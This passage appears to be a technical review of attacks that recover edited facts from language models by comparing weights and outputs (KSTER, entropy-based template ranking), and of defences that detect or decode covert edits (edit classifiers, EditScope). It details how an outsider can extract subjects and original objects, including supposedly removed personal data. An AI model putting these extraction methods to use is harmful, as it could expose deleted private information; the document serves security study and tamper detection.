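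The test's difficulty depends on the kind of subject. The outsider reads the key at the last token, so the false candidates easiest to mistake for an edited subject are presumably names that end the same way. IMDb must contain many people who share a surname with an edited person, which makes the test severe for people. But the two data sets also contain universities, companies and products, whose names are not much like those of film actors. A fairer test for Gazi University would add every other university in the world to the candidate list. Sun and colleagues give no breakdown by type of subject, so the fall could be larger in one group than in the overall figures.

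Recall was below 1 in every cell with 100 edits. Theorem G.13 guarantees a perfect list when its assumptions hold, so some assumption fails for a few names. Separability is the obvious one to suspect. On Qwen2.5 with CounterFact, adding millions of names raised the misses only from six per hundred to seven. This suggests that the missed subjects had not narrowly lost to many ordinary names, since the extra names should then have pushed out many more subjects.

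So the misses probably come from something specific to those subjects. The generic template may move their keys unusually far from those the editor used. Or the original 2,000 records may contain close lookalikes, such as another model of the same car, whose keys lie almost in the key space and take a place on the list. The paper analyzes failures to recover prompts, but not missed subjects. Listing the missed names, their scores and the names that replaced them would show which explanation is right.

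### Other templates

Sun and colleagues also repeated the attack with four other generic templates, again with 100 edits. One is about the subject's yearly earnings in dollars, another is about the subject's address, a third puts "We know that" before the name, and the fourth is "{}, who is {}". They say they did not cherry-pick the templates.

The choice of template made very little difference. On CounterFact with MEMIT, recall ranged from 0.93 to 0.96 for GPT-J, from 0.98 to 0.99 for Llama 3 and from 0.94 to 0.96 for Qwen2.5. On zsRE it was 0.98 or 0.99 for every model, template and editing method. The paper's text reports recall above 0.94 throughout, which is a slight overstatement, since GPT-J scored 0.93 with the template about dollars and a few other results are exactly 0.94.

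The last template is the most informative because it puts the name at the start of the sentence, where no earlier words can shape the key. On CounterFact with MEMIT, it still gave 0.94, 0.98 and 0.95 for the three models, within a point of the results for "The mother tongue of". An outsider therefore gains almost nothing from guessing how the editor's prompt began. For the same reason, this stage reveals little about the relation, so the outsider has to identify it some other way.

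### Estimating C from other text

In the main tests, the attacker has the editor's own covariance matrix, computed from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia. Sun and colleagues then replaced it with estimates from Wikipedia, WikiText and the Pile, at various sample sizes. For MEMIT, recall levelled off at 100 samples with all three sources. For AlphaEdit, 10 samples were enough for the best recall.

WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles, so the only real change of distribution is the Pile, a mixture of web pages, books, code and academic papers. The experiment also covered only Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model on which the attack works best. Still, the result is good for the attacker, who can collect 100 text samples in minutes.

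A "sample" here must be a passage of text with many tokens. If it were a single key, an estimate from 100 samples would have a rank of at most 100, and the space recovered by multiplying ΔW by that estimate would contain only combinations of 100 keys from ordinary text. A hundred passages of a few hundred tokens each can supply enough keys to cover the 14,336 dimensions of Llama 3's keys.

AlphaEdit edits should need less text than MEMIT edits because the outsider gets the recovered space from ΔW alone and needs P only to score the candidates. Even the numerator of the score doesn't require P. The recovered directions already lie in the space that P preserves, so a key's projection onto them has the same length whether or not one applies P first. A poor estimate of P therefore mainly affects the denominator, which is the length of the candidate's projected key, whereas a poor estimate of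 C in MEMIT tilts the recovered space itself.

Sun and colleagues don't report the size of the errors or the angular gap δθ between real names, so these estimates can't be compared with the error bound in Theorem G.16. The theorem also requires a perfect separation that the real names don't have. The experiment is therefore better evidence of robustness than the proof.

### Conditions that the tests held fixed

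All of these recall figures come from one team, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. *The Tokens Remember* (2026), a study of attacks that recover edited or deleted information from a released model, compares what different methods require. The comparison lists KSTER as needing the pre-edit model but no extra training, and doesn't test how many subjects KSTER finds.

In every test the pool contained the true subjects, and in the main tests it contained them exactly as the editor had spelled them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a predefined pool is a limitation. The attack returns N names even if the pool contains no edited subject, and there is no cut-off below which the outsider should distrust a score. Different spellings could also cause errors, because "Robert Kennedy" and "Robert F. Kennedy Jr." end in different tokens. Removing half of the edited subjects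 from the pool, or replacing their names with common variants, would show whether low scores reliably indicate that a subject is missing or spelled differently.

The tested subjects also come from benchmarks. Sun and colleagues motivate the attack with personal data such as a phone number, but they do not test it on edits that remove such data. The model may have barely seen a private person's name, or thousands of people may share it. If the name is shared, the attack can at best recover the name, and the outsider still has to work out which person it refers to.

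The need to know the editing method seems less serious. Subtracting the weights shows which layers changed, and a rank-one change at a single layer suggests ROME. An outsider could probably also tell MEMIT from AlphaEdit by multiplying ΔW by ordinary keys, since AlphaEdit's first update should give almost zero. If that fails, running both versions of the attack takes little extra work. These are inferences from the formulas, though, and the paper doesn't report what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong method. The attack also doesn't cover a developer who changes the facts by ordinary fine-tuning.

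Mixed updates are a bigger gap in the tests. A company that ships a new version of a model may well have both fine-tuned and edited it, and the weight difference is the sum of the two changes. Fine-tuning can change every entry of the matrix, so the rank no longer gives the number of edits, and the leading singular vectors may describe the fine-tuning. The candidates' keys would be less of a problem if the edit came last. The edit doesn't change anything below the shallowest edited matrix, so the outsider could compute the right keys by running the new model instead of the old one.

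### Rounded weights

Rounding adds some error to the weight difference even when a release contains only the edit. Sun and colleagues do not state the number format of the weights or the threshold below which they counted a singular value as zero, and they report no test at low precision. They also do not report separately how often the rank gave the correct N.

This could matter a good deal in practice, because Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 come in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. If an edit adds 0.00003 to a weight of that size, rounding removes the change, but if it adds 0.00007, rounding increases the change to 0.00012. In 32-bit precision the steps are about 65,000 times finer, so the problem almost disappears.

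If rounding errors give ΔW full rank, using its rank as the number of edited facts would give far too high a count. For Llama 3, where the edited matrix is 4,096 by 14,336, the count would be 4,096, and the attack would return every name in a pool of 2,000 candidates. Ignoring singular values no larger than the rounding noise avoids this, but could also discard weak edits.

For MEMIT, multiplying by C also enlarges some of the rounding errors. In the two-dimensional example where C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and the edited key is (1, 1), the row of the update is about (0.01, 0.99). An error of 0.005 in the second entry tilts the recovered key by about a tenth of a degree. The same error in the first entry, which C multiplies by 100, tilts it by 11 degrees. Rounding errors therefore do the most harm along the directions that ordinary text uses most. AlphaEdit avoids multiplying by C, so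 its edits might be easier to read from rounded weights.

The attack may still work on bfloat16 models. An edit concentrates its change in a few directions, whereas rounding errors spread over thousands, so the strongest components of ΔW may be much larger than the noise. The analyst could also keep only those components, which would remove most of the error before multiplication by C enlarges it. Sun and colleagues have released their code, so this would be easy to test by saving the edited model in bfloat16, loading it again, and running the same attack on the weight difference.

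## What comparing the two models' answers adds

The subject of an edit is much easier to identify from the weight difference than the relation or the target object, because those two enter through the residual, which an outsider can't test one candidate at a time. But the residual is meant to change the model's answers, so the outsider can look for its effect by asking both models the same questions.

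### Finding subjects from outputs alone

Sun and colleagues built an output-only search for subjects as a baseline for their weight-based one. It puts each name in the candidate pool into the generic template "The mother tongue of {} is" and runs both models. It then compares their probability distributions for the next token, P before the edit and Q after it, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

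D(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2

KL(P‖M) is the sum of P log(P/M) over all tokens. The divergence is zero if the two models give identical distributions and at most log 2 (0.69 with natural logarithms). The search returns the N names with the highest divergence.

A question about a university's mother tongue can reveal an edit to its headquarters, because edits also affect answers to other questions about the subject. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) gives the example of an edited model that completes "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) measures this effect in GPT-J with multi-step questions to which the target object is not a sensible answer. The target object's average probability rose from 0.27% in the unedited model to 41% after ROME edits.

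The output-only search therefore depends on a defect in the editing methods, and it would work less well on edits made by a cleaner method. With 100 MEMIT edits from CounterFact, it found 88% of the subjects in GPT-J, 68% in Llama 3 and 59% in Qwen2.5, compared with 94 to 99% for the weight-based search. It was also more sensitive to the wording of the question, with recall on GPT-J ranging from 0.80 to 0.88 across five generic templates. Asking several questions per name and adding up the divergences would probably help, but Sun and colleagues report results for only one question at a time.

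The baseline also has help that a real outsider would lack. It returns exactly N names, but someone without the weights cannot count the edits from the matrix rank.

### Scoring the possible questions

The second stage of KSTER looks for the relation using only the models' outputs. For each subject from the first stage, it tries 1,000 prompt templates and measures how much more certain the model's answer became after the edit. For 100 subjects, this takes 200,000 short queries, half to each model.

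The measure of uncertainty is the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token has all the probability. The score of a template is the relative entropy reduction:

score = (H_before − H_after) / (H_after + ε)

The constant ε is 10⁻⁹ and only prevents division by zero. Without it, the score equals H_before/H_after − 1, so in effect the attack ranks templates by the ratio of the two entropies.

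A large drop is likely because the editor optimises the new value vector until the model outputs the target object with near certainty. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports average probabilities of 98 to 99% for facts inserted by AlphaEdit or EMMET, a batch version of ROME, compared with 39 to 52% for facts recalled by unedited GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 and Llama 3.

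As a toy example, suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens and the edit moves Gazi University's headquarters to Glasgow. For the true template, the probabilities go from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.97 for Glasgow and 0.01 for each other token. A second template, which asks who founded the university, starts from the same probabilities, but the edit leaks into it and raises one token to 0.7 while the others fall to 0.1 each. The third template ends in a stock phrase, so the next word is nearly certain whatever name the template contains. Its leading token goes from 0.97 to 0.985, and the other three share the remainder equally.

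| Template | Entropy before | Entropy after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The headquarters of {} is in | 1.28 | 0.17 | 6.6 |
| {} was founded by | 1.28 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| {} is known all over the | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.78 |

The true template ranks first by a wide margin. If the outsider had picked the template with the lowest entropy after the edit, they would have chosen the stock phrase.

The score can miss a changed answer because entropy depends on how concentrated the probabilities are, not on which tokens have them. If the old model gives Ankara a probability of 0.97 and the new model gives Glasgow 0.97, the answer has changed completely but the score is zero. This could matter in the case that motivates the attack, since a model that has memorised Alice's phone number is presumably confident about it before the edit. The Jensen-Shannon divergence for such a swap is 0.62, close to its maximum,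 so it might work better for these templates. Sun and colleagues don't report using it to rank templates.

### How often the attack finds the relation

Sun and colleagues took their 1,000 templates from the first 2,000 records of both data sets and added others to reach the total. They compared the entropy ratio with the simpler rule of choosing the lowest post-edit entropy. With 100 MEMIT edits, the true template ranked as follows:

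| Model and data set | First, by ratio | First, by lowest entropy | Top 20, by ratio | Top 20, by lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CounterFact | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CounterFact | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, zsRE | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
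| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, zsRE | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

A random ranking would put the true template first once in 1,000 tries and in the top 20 about 2% of the time. The reported figures must apply only when the attacker already has the right subject, because GPT-J's 0.99 on CounterFact is higher than its subject recall of 0.95.

Using the old model as well as the edited one raises the chance of ranking the true template first by 13 to 16 percentage points on CounterFact, but it raises the chance of ranking it in the top 20 by at most four points on either data set. Someone who knows the subject and has only the edited model can therefore produce almost as good a shortlist. This is useful to a defender who never had the original weights, although they would first have to find the subject some other way.

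The first-place figures probably understate how well the attack works, because only an exact match counts. A paraphrase such as "{} is headquartered in" would be as useful to an attacker as the template the editor used. The true template ranks in the top five for 81 to 92% of the CounterFact edits, as we would expect if paraphrases often rank first.

Sun and colleagues also used a sentence-embedding model to measure the average semantic similarity between the true template and the five highest-ranked ones. It was 0.86 to 0.88 on CounterFact and 0.78 to 0.83 on zsRE. These values are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the similarity for five random templates. The lowest-entropy rule also scores within 0.03 of these values in every case, so the measure hardly distinguishes a better attack from a worse one.

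Sun and colleagues attribute the lower recall on zsRE to the more complex syntax of its question-and-answer format. A model may begin its reply to a question in several ways, which would add entropy unrelated to the fact. Another likely cause is that the model already knew some of the true answers that zsRE edits insert, so those edits had little uncertainty to remove.

Enlarging the pool to 10,000 templates, 9,000 of them written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, lowered top-20 recall on CounterFact by one or two points. On zsRE, recall fell by three points for GPT-J, four for Llama 3 and eleven for Qwen2.5 (from 0.63 to 0.52), although the paper's text wrongly gives two points as the largest drop overall.

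For AlphaEdit edits on CounterFact, top-20 recall was 1.00 on GPT-J, 0.96 on Qwen2.5 and 0.87 on Llama 3. On zsRE, recall ranged from 0.42 to 0.87 across the three models. For ROME, the true template was always in the top 20 on CounterFact, but each of these results covers only five edits.

### The original object

With a subject and a template, the attacker can query the unedited model for the original object. Sun and colleagues measured how often all the steps succeed together for 100 MEMIT edits, using the 1, 5 or 20 highest-ranked templates.

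| Model and data set | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CounterFact | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CounterFact | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, zsRE | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, zsRE | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The top-20 column is less impressive than it looks, because the attacker gets up to 20 answers for each subject with no indication of which is right. This may not matter to an attacker who can test the answers, for example by dialling phone numbers, but one who needs a single answer has about a one in three chance of getting the right one on CounterFact.

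The attack's last step, recovering the original object, also fails more often than one would expect. On GPT-J with CounterFact, both the subject and the true template are in the attack's top 20 for about 94% of the edits, but it recovers the original object for only 78%. If the unedited model's own answer counted as correct, asking it the right question would almost never fail. Sun and colleagues don't define the measure precisely, but they probably scored answers against the true object listed in the data set, which the model doesn't always know. In that case, some of the failures are facts that the unedited model never held, and an attacker would lose nothing by missing them.

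The last two rows of the table look wrong, possibly because of a labelling error. Qwen2.5 ranked the true zsRE template first for only 8% of edits, yet its end-to-end success is 25%. Llama 3 ranked it first for 33%, yet its end-to-end success is 7%. Paraphrased questions could explain some of Qwen2.5's extra successes, but swapping the two rows would make both models' results consistent with GPT-J's. The CounterFact rows don't have this problem.

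*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes another way to recover the original object of an edited fact. A learned prefix, a short run of vectors placed before the question, makes the edited model give its old answer. Training raises the probability of the old answer, makes it more likely than the new one, limits changes on unrelated text, and pulls the edited model's predictions towards those of the unedited model. One prefix covers many edits. Because training requires the unedited model, the method helps a defender who no longer has that model only if a prefix trained on some edits also works on others.

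### The target object

Getting the target object should be at least as easy, since the outsider only has to ask the edited model instead of the unedited one. But Sun and colleagues don't appear to have measured this. When describing the attack, they say they will report results for "target object extraction", but their evaluation presents the same figures as recovery of original outputs, and their procedure queries the unedited model. The figures above therefore appear to measure recovery of the original object only. Youssef and colleagues do measure recovery of the target object, but they get it from the edited weights without a prompt.

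After 100 MEMIT edits from CounterFact, Llama 3 produced the exact target object for 95% of the editing prompts and 52% of the paraphrases. A rough estimate combining the 95% figure with the recalls for subjects and templates suggests that the highest-ranked template alone would yield the target object for about 48% of edits, compared with 32% for the original object. Successful paraphrases would raise the 48%.

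Because the edit leaks into other questions, an outsider might not even need to know which relation was edited. If an edited model names New York when asked about the Eiffel Tower's colour, an outsider could ask a dozen unrelated questions about the tower and look for an answer that recurs where it makes no sense. This is untested, and it would probably work better for ROME, which leaks heavily, than for methods that leak less.

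### Where the entropy score fails

Sun and colleagues examined the cases where the score didn't rank the true template near the top for Llama 3 on CounterFact. In these cases, the true templates' ranks fell into two clusters, one from 6 to 100 and one at the very bottom, around 700 to 1,000.

They illustrate the upper cluster with the band Anaal Nathrakh. The editing template, "{}, that was created in {}", ranked 17th, behind templates such as "The headquarters of {} is in {}" and "{} was developed in {}". They attribute this to the model not recognising the name as a musical group and treating it as something with a location, like a company or a piece of software. The edit then makes the model more certain about many questions about location at once.

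This failure is mild, because "was developed in" is nearly a paraphrase of "was created in", and an attacker who used it would probably get the same place from the unedited model. The failure also fits the leak described earlier, since *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* found that the target object becomes more likely for questions that share either the subject or the relation with the edit. A template about a band's place of origin has the same subject as every competing template and nearly the same relation as some of them.

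In the bottom cluster, the edit raises the entropy. In the four-token example, suppose the old model gives Ankara a probability of 0.97, and the edited model gives Glasgow 0.5 and Ankara 0.48. The entropy rises from 0.17 to 0.79, and the score is −0.79. Templates that the edit didn't affect score about zero, so in these failures the true template ranks below all of them, at the end of the ranking rather than in the middle.

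Sun and colleagues call these cases "confused edits". They suggest that the requested change conflicted with the statistics in C, so the update moved the model only part of the way to the target. This is plausible, because MEMIT only approximates the requested values, but they don't compare the requested and achieved changes for the failed edits. The old model's confidence may matter just as much, since a partial edit raises entropy only if the old model was fairly confident in its answer. In either case, an attacker could recover some of these edits by checking the bottom of the ranking as well as the top.

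### Judging a single fact without the old model

A defender who has downloaded a suspicious model may want to know whether someone planted a particular claim in it. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for this task. The classifiers label a fact as edited or unedited using only the edited model's response to a prompt about that fact.

The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN, using 1,000 facts from CounterFact or zsRE in each setting. Unlike the other two methods, MEND and MALMEN train a separate network to produce the weight changes. The defender wouldn't know the editing prompt, so the researchers tested with paraphrases and kept only the edits that worked on them. This left 127 to 878 facts per setting.

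The classifier's inputs were the final-layer hidden state at the prompt's last token and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. It was an AdaBoost model, which combines many simple decision trees, and was trained on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged facts that were edited) and recall (the share of edited facts that were flagged). Half the facts in each test set were edited.

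| Editing method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |

Classifiers trained on the same facts in the unedited models scored between 46 and 50, so they couldn't identify edits from the facts alone. The signal seems to be mostly the overconfidence that KSTER also uses. For MEMIT edits to GPT-J, a classifier using only the output probabilities scored 86.7 on zsRE and 75.6 on CounterFact, within about two points of the full classifier. Using only the top ten probabilities worked nearly as well in most settings, which could suit an online service that reveals only those.

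Training a classifier requires known edits, which a defender doesn't have for the suspicious model, so Youssef and colleagues trained classifiers on edits they had made to the base models and tested them on edits to fine-tuned versions of those models. On GPT-JT, an instruction-tuned GPT-J, the scores for ROME were 91.1 on zsRE and 92.5 on CounterFact, and those for MEMIT were 79.4 and 79.1. Only the CounterFact scores support the paper's description of these results as on a par with the original setting, because the zsRE scores fell by seven and nine points.

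When the classifier was also trained on one data set and tested on the other, its scores stayed between 70 and 77 for MEMIT but fell as low as 6.8 for MALMEN. Every test assumed the defender knew which editing method the attacker had used.

Another test paired each edited fact with an unedited one that has the same object, such as an edit placing the Eiffel Tower in Berlin and the fact that Marlene Dietrich was born there. The MEMIT score on GPT-J fell from 88.7 to 71.3 on zsRE and from 77.9 to 72.8 on CounterFact, so part of the original performance came from which objects appeared rather than from traces of editing. The unedited facts were also fairly easy to distinguish from the edited ones, because the models gave low probabilities to most of the unedited answers. Well-known facts would presumably cause more false alarms, because models are confident about them.

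False alarms matter most if someone uses such a classifier to search for edits. For MEMIT on GPT-J with CounterFact, it detected 76.7% of the edited facts with a precision of 79.0%, so it also flagged about 20% of the unedited ones. If a model had 100 edited facts among 10,000 candidates, the classifier would flag about 77 of the edited facts and roughly 2,000 unedited ones. Even with the ROME figures for GPT-J on zsRE, the best in the study, more than half of the flagged facts would be false alarms.

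## Decoders trained to read an edit from the weights

Youssef and colleagues designed EditScope for defenders who don't know which facts to check and don't have the original weights. A classifier that judges one fact at a time is little help to these defenders, and they can't compute the weight difference. EditScope reads the edited matrix and outputs the target object, without a prompt about the fact or a list of candidates.

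### How EditScope works

The edited matrix in Llama 3 has about 59 million entries, far too many for a new network to learn to interpret from a few hundred examples. EditScope instead puts the matrix back in its original position in the language model and uses that model to decode the edit.

The defender first makes a set of training edits with known target objects, each of which yields one edited matrix. For each training example, EditScope places one of these matrices in the model and feeds in five new tokens with random embeddings. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights of a single layer to make the target object more likely as the next token. The five tokens are the same for every example, so the model can only predict the right object by using the edited matrix.

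If the trained layer is the edited one, training changes the attention weights and the first MLP matrix but not the edited matrix. To read a suspicious model, the defender inserts that model's version of the edited matrix into the trained decoder and feeds in the same five tokens.

### Accuracy on seen and unseen relations

Youssef and colleagues kept 100 successful single-fact edits for each of 31 CounterFact relations. They trained on 600 edits from 20 relations and used another 100 to decide when to stop training. They tested on 300 more edits from the same 20 relations and on 330 edits from the other 11. They trained separate decoders for ROME and for r-ROME, an improved variant. The table gives the percentage of target objects that the decoder produced correctly, averaged over five runs.

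| Model | ROME, seen relations | ROME, unseen relations | r-ROME, seen relations | r-ROME, unseen relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 96.5 | 91.2 | 94.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 91.2 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |

The decoder may have seen many of the unseen relations' objects during training, because five of the 31 relations have a language as their object and at least eight have a city. It could then be choosing from a list of familiar objects. A stricter test would hold out the objects themselves.

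A second data set gives some evidence against this worry. Youssef and colleagues built it from the knowledge base YAGO 4.5, with 15 relations such as the founder of a company or the director of a film. Its target objects include "Toby Neugebauer" and "High Voltage Software", which are unlikely to recur often. They report that scores are slightly lower than on CounterFact and attribute the drop to YAGO's longer objects.

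### Why meaningless tokens are enough

Youssef and colleagues attribute the high accuracy mainly to overfitting, in which an edit makes the target object excessively probable. Measurements in *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) support this for GPT-2 XL. Across 1,000 facts, the unedited model gave the original object an average probability of 0.045. After editing, the target object averaged 0.87 with ROME and 0.61 with MEMIT. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, however, ROME raised the average only from about 0.00002 to 0.0002. This is surprisingly low, given that the edits reliably changed the model's preferred answer, and may reflect how the researchers tokenised the objects.

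Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, though. An edit makes the target object probable when the prompt contains the subject's name, and EditScope's five tokens don't contain any names.

ROME's formula suggests how the decoder gets around this. When the edited matrix receives an input x, the edit adds the residual r multiplied by

kᵀC⁻¹x / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This number is 1 for the subject's own key, but it can also be large for other inputs. A decoder that reads many edits with one prompt needs an x that makes the number large and positive whichever subject the editor chose.

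In a two-dimensional toy example, C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and two separate edits have the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1). For the input (100, 0), each edit adds 0.99 times its residual, because the keys have the same first component. For an ordinary input such as (10, 0), each adds only a tenth as much. Training might therefore work by producing an unusually large input along a direction that most subjects' keys share.

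This would also explain why accuracy depends on which layer is trained. In the ROME tests, training the edited layer or any single earlier one gave high accuracy, and accuracy fell steadily for layers further above the edit. Only weights in or below the edited layer can change x, so training a later layer leaves x as the random tokens produce it. Youssef and colleagues likewise suggest that training the earlier layers adapts the tokens' representations, but they don't measure how strongly those representations activate each edit.

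### MEND, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

These three methods each change five or six matrices, so Youssef and colleagues trained only the layer just before the edited ones. They again inserted one fact at a time and averaged the results over three runs.

| Method | Model | Seen relations | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 91.2 | 83.4 |
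| MEMIT | Mistral (7B) | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 (8B) | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The MEND result is notable because MEND doesn't use a formula like ROME's. Mistral's lower score may be partly due to settings that Youssef and colleagues didn't tune.

The AlphaEdit rows give a baseline for roughly how well a decoder does by guessing common objects when it can't read the matrix. The high scores for the other methods are therefore not lucky guesses, although the decoder could still be picking from objects it has seen.

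Youssef and colleagues say the AlphaEdit failure occurs because the method avoids overfitting to the target object. This is hard to reconcile with *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*, which found that models gave near-certain answers after AlphaEdit edits, though it used a different set of edits.

The projection P seems a more likely cause. In the toy example, P would remove the first dimension, which ordinary text uses heavily, and the two keys would become (0, 1) and (0, −1). With the shared direction gone, any input that adds a positive multiple of one edit's residual would add a negative multiple of the other's, so no single input could be used to read both edits.

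AlphaEdit doesn't hide the subject in the same way. Sun and colleagues still found nearly all of the edited subjects, because someone with both sets of weights can test each name separately and doesn't need one input that works for every edit.

### Finding the edited layer

A decoder trained for one layer is useful only if the defender knows which layer was edited. A defender with both the original and edited weights can find that layer immediately by subtracting one set from the other. Youssef and colleagues looked for a sign of the edit that is visible in the edited weights alone.

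Every row of a ROME update is a multiple of the same vector, so each row points in one of two opposite directions. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the rows point the same way. Adding the update therefore pushes most rows of the original matrix in one direction and makes them more alike. Youssef and colleagues measured this effect by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of rows.

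In GPT-2 XL, the average is 0.00009 for the unedited matrix and between 0.0055 and 0.018 after an edit, depending on the relation. In GPT-J, it rises from 0.0002 to between 0.0016 and 0.0053. The defender can identify the edited matrix by comparing matrices across the model's layers, without needing the original. Youssef and colleagues show this separation in plots but don't report a false-alarm rate.

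The check fails on Llama 3 because about half of the rows point in each of two opposite directions, so they cancel out and the average stays close to zero. For that model, a weaker sign of tampering is how it responds to the bottom-rank approximations used to undo edits.

### Predicting the relation

It is hard to infer the rest of a fact from its target object. "Glasgow", for example, could be a birthplace, a headquarters or a twin city. Youssef and colleagues therefore trained a second, simpler decoder to identify the relation from ROME-edited matrices.

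They reduced each matrix to 50 numbers using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of examples varies most. They then trained a logistic regression classifier to predict the relation from those numbers, using 50 edits per relation, and tested it on 50 others. They repeated this five times with different sets of relations. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

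| Relations to choose from | Random baseline | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, CounterFact | 50.6 | 99.4 | 96.0 | 92.4 |
| 10, CounterFact | 10.3 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 56.7 |
| 15, CounterFact | 6.8 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 44.1 |
| 30, CounterFact | 3.6 | 64.9 | 57.2 | 26.6 |
| 15, Yago | 6.8 | 92.3 | 83.9 | 74.3 |

These results are well above chance, but with 30 relations the classifier is wrong on Llama 3 nearly three times out of four. It also can't identify a relation that was missing from its training set, whereas EditScope can read edits from unseen relations.

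The classifier may be more accurate on Yago because it recognises the kind of object rather than the relation itself. Yago's 15 relations mostly have different kinds of object, such as rivers, bands and airport codes, while CounterFact's "mother tongue" and "official language" both have languages as objects. If this explanation is right, most of the classifier's mistakes on CounterFact should be between relations with the same kind of object, which would be easy to check.

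### Combining the object with the subject

EditScope recovers an edit's target object but not its subject. KSTER first finds the subject by ranking candidate keys, then uses later queries to find the objects. Nobody appears to have combined the two, but someone with both sets of weights could run them on the same edit. If KSTER returned Gazi University and EditScope returned Glasgow, they could look for question templates that make the edited model answer "Glasgow" for that university. This might narrow the 1,000 templates faster than entropy does, especially where the edit only replaced one confident answer with another.

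A defender without the original weights would have a harder time. They could go through a large list of facts and keep those for which the model answers "Glasgow", but many of these answers would be correct. The classifiers in *Has this Fact been Edited?* could help sort them, although their accuracy dropped when the edited and unedited facts had the same object, as they would here.

### What the training set requires

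EditScope needs only 700 edits for training and validation. But its user has to obtain those edits, which weakens the claim that it doesn't need the original weights.

In the experiments, the training and test matrices were all edited from the same original matrix. A defender copying this procedure has to edit that original too. If the suspicious model is a tampered copy of Llama 3, they can download the real Llama 3 and edit it, but they could then also undo the tampering by restoring the original matrix. EditScope would still help an investigator who wants to know what the attacker inserted, but not a user who only wants a clean model.

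The relation classifier depends even more directly on the original matrix. PCA first subtracts the average of the training matrices, which all contain the same original matrix. This removes the original, so the classifier in effect receives the weight difference minus the average edit.

The defender can't get the unedited model when an attacker fine-tunes a public model, edits the result and publishes only the edited version. The defender could train a decoder on edits to the public model and hope it carries over, or insert further edits into the suspicious model and train on those. In the second case, the hidden edit would be part of every training matrix, so training wouldn't teach the decoder to report it. Youssef and colleagues don't test either option.

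The defender also has to guess the editing method, since each decoder was trained and tested on edits from a single method. There is no result for a decoder trained on ROME edits and tested on MEMIT edits. Every test matrix contained an edit, so it is unclear what a decoder would output for an unedited one. Presumably it would still name some object, so the defender would need separate evidence of tampering before trusting the output.

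### Readers trained on ordinary fine-tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, that makes a fine-tuned model answer a question about its own training. They fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a model, each to bring up a particular topic whenever the prompt contained a secret three-digit code, and trained the adapter on all but 100 of them. On the remaining 100, the answers for Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

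The same method never recovered the codes in 100 attempts on any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that setting off a hidden behaviour may be easier than working out what normally triggers it. EditScope has a similar limitation, since it sets off the edit without revealing the subject. For knowledge edits, however, the "trigger" is a key vector that appears linearly in ΔW, which is why KSTER can find it.

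*From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) tried to recover instruction documents from adapters that encode them. Running the adapted model recovered 39 to 44% of the key instructions, while the best decoder that used only the weights recovered about 22%. EditScope similarly runs the edited matrix, whereas the relation classifier treats it as a list of numbers. This may partly explain why EditScope does so much better, though the two tasks are too different for a direct comparison. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) classified adapters successfully from the numbers alone, so assigning a label doesn't always require running the model.

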